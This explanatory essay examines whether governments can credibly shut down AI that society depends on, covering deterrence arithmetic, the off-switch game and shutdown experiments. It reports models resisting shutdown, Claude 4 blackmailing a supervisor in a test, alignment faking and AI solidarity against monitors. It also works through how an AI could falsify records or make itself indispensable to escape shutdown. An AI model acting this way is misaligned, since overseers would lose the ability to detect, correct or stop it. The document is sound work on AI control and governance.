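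People who depended on Altman had forced the board to back down. According to Second Thoughts, senior employees were about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal threatened the deal. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed him, also signed it.

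The employees' threat passed Selten's test. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave without losing much. If the board had held out, it would have kept a company with hardly any staff while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft. The New York Times reported that Helen Toner, a director, told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But even a director willing to destroy the company would have gained little if its work carried on elsewhere.

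The board also handled Altman's dismissal badly. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts, repeats a rumour that the other three directors rushed because they feared Sutskever would change his mind, and notes that they never gave a compelling explanation. One reader commented under his essay that the board had some support until people realised it had no real reason to dismiss him, and that an authority with a good reason to switch off an AI would succeed. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

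An authority with published criteria and evidence of danger might well hold out longer than this board did. But it would also need engineers to carry out the shutdown, and those engineers might work for the company whose AI it was shutting down.

### Permission that runs out

A government could also issue permits that expire, as some agents' credentials do. Officials could then stop an AI by not renewing its permit, much as Japanese governors kept reactors off by doing nothing. A proposed California initiative, described in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, would create a commission to issue annual certifications to AI companies. The commission could modify or revoke the certifications and issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm.

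A licence's expiry date does not guarantee a shutdown. The Indian Point nuclear plant supplied about a quarter of the electricity used in and around New York City. One of its reactors kept running after its licence reached its expiry date in September 2013, and regulators did not renew the licence until 2018. Under American federal law, a licence for continuing work does not expire while the agency is still considering a renewal request that arrived on time. Unless Congress made an exception, the same rule would apply to a federal permit for the example country's grid AI.

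A strict expiry date would not lower C, so renewal could become a formality. The date would also mean that a paperwork backlog or budget dispute could shut down a safe AI by accident, and that an official could harm a company by deliberately leaving its application unprocessed.

### Practice shutdowns

A government that regularly stopped a small part of its AI would show developers that it was willing to act and give the people affected practice in coping without it. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers build services that survive the loss. The example country could disconnect the grid AI in one province for an hour each month.

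Practice would also reveal parts of the AI that people had forgotten. Newman pointed out in 2023 that to stop GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to turn off ChatGPT, several programming interfaces and an unknown number of internal experiments. Microsoft would have had to turn off its own copies separately. Even after a successful shutdown, staff can restart a system by mistake, as Microsoft's did during testing a week after the company withdrew its chatbot Tay.

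A shutdown drill announced in advance and held at a quiet hour, such as three on a Sunday morning, shows little about what a shutdown would do on a weekday in January. Hospitals would ask for exemptions, and the government would be tempted to grant them, even though hospitals are among the places where it most needs to know the effects. Drills can also go wrong, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986.

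Practicing shutdowns also requires a switch that works at any moment, and The Indian Express reports concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch built into an AI's software. In the example country, an enemy who did so could cause a harm of 40 with a single command. Requiring several people to approve each shutdown would make such an attack harder, but it would slow down an emergency shutdown and give a developer more people to lobby.

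### MIRI's Off Switch

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world halt dangerous AI work on demand. The halt would be a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems, which they think might have to last for decades.

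MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that having an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca. It would let governments impose strict limits if they ever had the political will. The proposal is open to the hollow-option argument, since governments may lack that will when the time comes. A ban on building new models has a low C because nobody depends on a model that does not exist yet. But if hospitals and power grids already ran on the most advanced models, a ban on deploying them could be close to a full shutdown.

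Barnett and Scher also consider a world in which countries slow down AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. A country that sabotages a foreign AI does not lose its own hospitals, so its C is low and its threat could be more believable than one from the AI's own government. But the victim might retaliate, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. For the threat to work, projects would also have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them.

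### California's emergency power

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. The order did not itself require companies to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). One proposal for the officials and experts to consider was a kill switch that an independent organisation would keep checking (TheWrap, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*). Newsom admitted that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

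The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduces the panel's four members. Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer, and Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich are academics who work on governing technology. The state agency that wrote the report also consulted California's emergency services office.

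Under the recommendations Newsom released on 18 November, state officials could order a model to stop if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

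Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would have to prepare ways to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, and that independent testers would regularly check that these worked. The state would step in only if a company could not or would not act, and would fully shut down a system only as a last resort. The article also notes that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

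This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, since officials would have several measures they might really use. Some of those measures would do the public very little harm. Another recommendation would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, without interrupting any service that people rely on today. A threat to do that is much easier to believe than a threat to turn off the grid.

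A threat to shut down a widely used model is less convincing. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and by the time they had it they might be too late. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes duties for AI companies, but not for the hospitals and utilities that would have to manage without the model. California could therefore get better at shutting a model down without becoming any better prepared for its loss.

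The officials would also rely on outside auditors for much of their evidence. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they keep getting work, according to CalMatters. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider choosing which auditor examines which company. It also wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence.

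For now, a developer that ignores a warning from California risks lawsuits and bad publicity, but not an emergency shutdown order from the state. The federal AI Kill Switch Act has not passed. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

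## Would the threat change how a misaligned AI behaves?

A developer fears a shutdown because the developer would lose money. Whether an AI has anything to lose depends on what its training has led it to pursue. If a shutdown would keep the AI from achieving its goals, a government might be able to deter the AI as well as its developer. That would help most when the AI has a hidden goal, because its developer then doesn't know there is anything to correct.

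### When misbehaviour would not pay

An AI that weighs up consequences would behave if it expected to lose more than it gained by misbehaving:

chance of detection × chance of a response × AI's loss from a shutdown > AI's gain from misbehaving

The loss and the gain measure how far an outcome hinders or helps the AI's goals. This scale is unrelated to the one on which a full shutdown does the example country a harm of 40.

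Suppose the payments AI could gain 5 by secretly diverting money to buy computing time, and would keep that gain even if it were later shut down. It would lose 20 if it were shut down, and people have a 60% chance of noticing the theft. The threat deters the AI only if the chance that people would shut it down after noticing is above 5/(0.6 × 20), or about 42%. If a shutdown would also take back the gain, the threshold falls to about 33%.

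If the theft causes the country 10 units of harm and the government can only respond by shutting everything down, nobody will order a shutdown. The chance of a response is then zero, so the threat doesn't deter the AI, however much it would lose in a shutdown.

The government would be willing to stop only the payments AI, because stopping it does a harm of 6. Suppose the same model also runs the grid, the hospitals and the freight, so that losing payments takes away only a quarter of the 20, or 5. Even if the government were certain to respond, the AI would expect to lose 0.6 × 5, or 3, by stealing, and it would gain 5. To deter the AI, a partial shutdown would have to take away more than about 8.3. So a sanction that a government is willing to use, and that frightens a developer, may still not deter the AI.

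A more basic problem, raised in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), is that a misaligned AI should expect to be shut down anyway, so threatening it with shutdown adds nothing. Companies own their AIs and have a strong incentive to switch off or retrain any whose goals only partly match their own. In the example, suppose the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of being replaced however well it behaves. The threat then matters only in the other 40% of cases. Even if a response were certain, the AI's expected loss would be only 0.4 × 0.6 × 20, or 4.8, so it would still steal.

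Dependence makes this problem smaller, because an AI that society can't replace can expect to keep running if it behaves. It has more to lose from being shut down than a chatbot that its developer will retire next year. But dependence also makes people less willing to shut it down.

### What the AI would have to be like

For the threat to change its behavior, the AI would have to know that it is an AI, that people can stop it, and what would lead them to do so. Present models have at least some of these abilities. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did about as well as people, and sometimes better, on most tests of working out what someone else believes. An AI with that ability could also work out that a government was bluffing, for example if officials had published an estimate that a shutdown would do a harm of 40.

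For the threat to change its behavior, a misaligned AI would also have to value continuing to run, or value something it could get only by running. It would count as valuing this if it reliably gave up other things to stay in operation, whether or not it felt anything. An AI that valued running only until it finished a task would have no reason to avoid a shutdown after that. An AI would also have no reason to avoid a shutdown if it expected its successor to pursue the same goal.

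Finally, the threat works only if the AI does better by behaving than by misbehaving and hiding it. Suppose the government is certain to respond, and the payments AI can cut the chance of detection from 60% to 10% by falsifying some records, which lowers its payoff by 1. Stealing openly would gain it 5 but carry an expected loss of 12 from a shutdown. If it also falsified the records, the expected loss from a shutdown would fall to 2, and it would come out 2 ahead. The threat would then lead the AI to hide its theft, which it would have committed openly if the threat were empty.

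Anthropic once produced a misaligned version of Claude to see whether it would hide its goals during safety tests. According to Salib and Goldstein, the model reasoned that it should appear aligned until it had passed them. Because the misalignment was deliberate, the experiment is little evidence of how often such models arise by accident. But it suggests that a model can work out for itself that hiding its goals is to its advantage.

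### Indifferent to shutdown, or afraid of it

A government can't deter an AI by threatening to shut it down if the AI doesn't care whether it keeps running. Some researchers are trying to build such an AI because it would have no reason to resist a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues in which small programs collect coins on a grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. An ordinary program learns to press the button whenever that leads to more coins. Cullen and colleagues trained their programs to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but to have no preference between a longer game and a shorter one, so the programs chose between the two at random.

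Thorstad objects that this makes an AI less useful, since it is often worth letting an AI run longer. It also makes deterrence impossible, because the prospect of a shutdown would not change what the AI did beforehand. People could stop such an AI without a struggle, but they would actually have to stop it, and a dependent society would still face the original problem that nobody wants to shut the AI down.

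An AI that does care about continuing to run has a reason to behave, but also a reason to undermine the threat of shutdown. It could hide what it is doing, resist a shutdown attempt, or make itself indispensable so that people are less likely to attempt one.

Suppose officials put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and a full shutdown would cause 25 units of harm. The stopping threshold is then 25%, so they should stop the AI. If the AI had already taken on enough extra work to raise the harm to 40, the threshold would be 40% and they should leave it running. The AI would have protected itself from shutdown without tampering with the off switch, and it would be just as dangerous to people as before.

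This is an inference from the arithmetic. Researchers have not caught an AI doing it, and it would be hard to catch. A hospital scheduler that wanted to protect itself might offer to order the medicines too, and might advise the managers that they no longer needed the last clerk. A scheduler that only wanted to help might do the same, and the advice might be right. If developers keep the models that customers can't do without and retire the rest, the surviving models will be hard to switch off even if none of them tried to be. A hospital can protect itself in either case by not letting the AI decide which staff the hospital still needs.

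A government that used other AIs to watch for misbehaviour might also detect less than it expected. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way humans protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents, perhaps something like "AI solidarity". If monitoring systems behaved that way outside experiments, they might not report an AI when they expected that doing so would get it shut down.

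### An AI that wants to be switched off

Conitzer considers giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down. The AI would work inside a weak enclosure, which sits inside a much stronger one, with an off button between the two. Developers would design the weak enclosure so that an AI with any ability dangerous enough to worry them could escape it and reach the button. For example, they could set up a website that switches the AI off if it visits. An AI that had gained free access to the internet would then go there first. A less capable AI couldn't reach the button, so it would pursue its second goal, the useful work people want from it.

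Developers could instead promise to shut the AI down once it had done its work well. Shutdown would then be the reward, and the threat would be to keep the AI running. But a dependent country would find this promise as hard to keep as the usual threat, because shutting the AI down completely would do the country a harm of 40. If the AI cared only about the copy that was running, the country could perhaps stop that copy and start another.

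Conitzer also worries that an AI might work for years without finding a way to the button, while society comes to rely on it, perhaps for survival. If the AI then got out and switched itself off, society would suffer the full harm of an unplanned shutdown. It might go back to a slightly less capable version. But if the AI escaped because of some change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older version might now be able to escape too. Conitzer therefore suggests ways out that an AI will find either immediately or never.

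Developers might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the weak enclosure and turning the AI back on, which would defeat the purpose of the warning. He fears that competition could push them to do this repeatedly. The pressure would be greater if the shutdown had left a country without electricity.

### The off-switch game

Nobody would need to threaten an AI that had its own reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how an AI could have such a reason. Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has a plan in mind and can do one of three things:

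- It can go ahead without giving her the chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can tell her the plan and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

Suppose a freight AI plans to move all deliveries to the night. It estimates a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it would harm her by 20. If it goes ahead at once, the expected value to her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for her decision, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it if it is and switch the AI off if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or 7.

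So the robot waits, because it can learn from her choice whether its plan is good. The 6 units it gains by waiting equal the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a human who chooses correctly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be good or bad.

This depends on what makes her press the switch.

| What the human does | Value of waiting | Value of going ahead | What the robot should do |
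|---|---|---|---|
| Presses only if the plan is bad | 7 | 1 | Wait |
| Never presses | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Presses half the time, at random | 0.5 | 1 | Go ahead |

Dependence moves the human from the first row to the second. The game assumes that switching the robot off does her no harm. If she depended on it so much that switching it off would do her a harm of 40, she would tolerate a plan that did a harm of 20. She would let the robot go ahead whether the plan was good or bad, so the robot would learn nothing about the plan when she didn't press the switch. If waiting for her delayed the robot even slightly, it would do better to act without asking.

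Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In words, the robot's incentive to wait is

σ² × (how fast her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

If she never presses, she is no more likely to allow a good plan than a bad one, so the first part is zero. When the robot expects the plan to be good, the second part is also zero because she never overrules it, so the robot has no incentive to wait. When it expects the plan to be bad, its incentive to wait is negative, and it would do better to switch itself off, as long as she loses nothing when it does.

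Dependence makes her silence less informative, but it makes her decision to press the switch more informative. Someone who presses it despite suffering a harm of 40 must expect something very bad if the AI keeps running. Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown requests in general. An emphatic request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an AI that cares what people want should become more willing to stop. He compares such an AI to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

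A dependent country could recover much of what it has lost by letting people refuse one plan without switching off the AI. Refusing night deliveries would do little harm, even if losing the freight AI would be a disaster. The robot could then learn something from the human's answer again. But she must still be able to recognise a bad plan, and she may not be able to if everyone who understood freight has retired.

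A limitation that matters more for misaligned AI is that the robot in the game defers because it wants what the human wants. If a freight AI only wanted lorries to arrive on time, seeing someone reach for the switch would teach it nothing about its own goal, only that the person was about to get in the way. Even a well-meaning robot may have good reason not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. An AI that was sure it understood the grid better than any minister might see the minister in the same way. Designers can make an AI less sure of itself, but one that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them.

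### How models have responded to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in a study that Thorstad examines in detail, tested whether thirteen existing models would let people shut them down. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

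The researchers then added an instruction to comply with a shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced its rate only to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models had simply been unsure which instruction mattered more. In a similar test, they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. The resistance disappeared, and it did not return when they added that a more capable system would replace the model. A model that wanted above all to survive should have been most likely to resist then. The models also complied when the request to shut down came after they had finished the maths, which suggests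 that they had resisted earlier in order to complete the task.

The behavior of Anthropic's Claude 4 in a scenario devised by Lynch and colleagues (2025) looks more like self-preservation. The model had access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It had received no order, so confusion about how to comply with one can't explain the threat. It put pressure on the supervisor and didn't tamper with the off switch, so the outcome depended on whether he was still willing to use it.

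Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this shows future models are likely to resist when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons to doubt that the maths experiment supports this conclusion. Nothing in the experiment would have caused serious harm. It was a single study of a single task. Once the researchers had asked for compliance, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. In the Google DeepMind test, which did not include Grok 4, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance.

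The first two reasons are good, but they also apply to the reassuring results. A model that stops a maths exercise on request might still refuse to stop running a power grid. The fourth reason is weaker in a society that depends on AI, because the instructions may be unclear. A hospital will have told its scheduler to keep the operating theatres running whatever happens, and a government may then tell it to stop. The same kind of conflict led the models in the maths experiment to resist. Developers have also released more capable models since these tests, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

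GPT-5 complied because someone had told it to stop, and it would presumably have complied just as readily if it had nothing to lose, so its obedience is not evidence of deterrence. To test deterrence, researchers would have to give a model a chance to misbehave, vary how likely it thought a shutdown would be if it did, and see whether it misbehaved less as that chance rose. They would also need a comparison group told only that the behaviour was unwelcome, because a threat conveys that too. None of these experiments did this. They show that some models notice a coming shutdown and act to prevent it, which is part of what deterrence requires, but not that any model has behaved better because it feared a shutdown.

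### Offering rewards instead

If an AI expects to be shut down whatever it does, people could try offering it a reward for behaving well. A hospital might let its scheduling AI use some computing time as it likes until it is caught misbehaving. Withdrawing that time would hardly disturb the hospital, so the AI would have reason to believe that managers would do it. Suppose the computing time is worth 10 to the AI and managers are certain to withdraw it if they detect misbehaviour. With a 60% chance of detection, the AI would expect to lose 6 by misbehaving, which outweighs a gain of 5 from the misbehaviour. A reward can therefore work where a threat of full shutdown fails, though it still depends on detection.

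The AI must also believe that it will get the reward. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs cannot currently make enforceable contracts, and that an AI's owner can lawfully take back anything the owner has promised it. They propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

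They begin with a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking includes shutting an AI down for good.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. But they could also trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an exchange like this might be worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 such exchanges, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

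They argue that a simple right not to be shut down would work less well. It would benefit AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to take it back. It is also fragile, because no such right could keep both sides at peace if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. In a society that depends on AI, people would give up the option of shutdown and get very little in return.

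Salib and Goldstein discuss several objections to their trade proposal. One is that an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful, until it could defeat humanity at almost no risk and no longer needed to trade. They reply that an AI strong enough to be dangerous would attack anyway if it had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. The law could also make the rights conditional on the AI not increasing its ability to harm people. Their reply assumes that such an AI would attack if it had no rights, and the shutdown experiments are far from establishing that.

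Another objection is that people may eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI could still gain by leaving less valuable work to people, just as a busy lawyer may pay an accountant to do her taxes even if she could do them faster herself. They concede that this would fail if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

Contracts don't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Peace also requires the AI to be patient. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players cared less about later exchanges, they would generally just need more of them. But no number of exchanges would be enough if each were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before. All future trade would then be worth at most 3,000 to the AI, while an attack would be worth 5,000.

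Dependence would also give the AI bargaining power. An AI that is free to make contracts is presumably free to turn them down. If the example country's hospitals and power stations could not run without it, the AI could demand far more than computing time and threaten to stop work. The government would have good reason to believe the threat, and the country would lose 40 if the AI carried it out.
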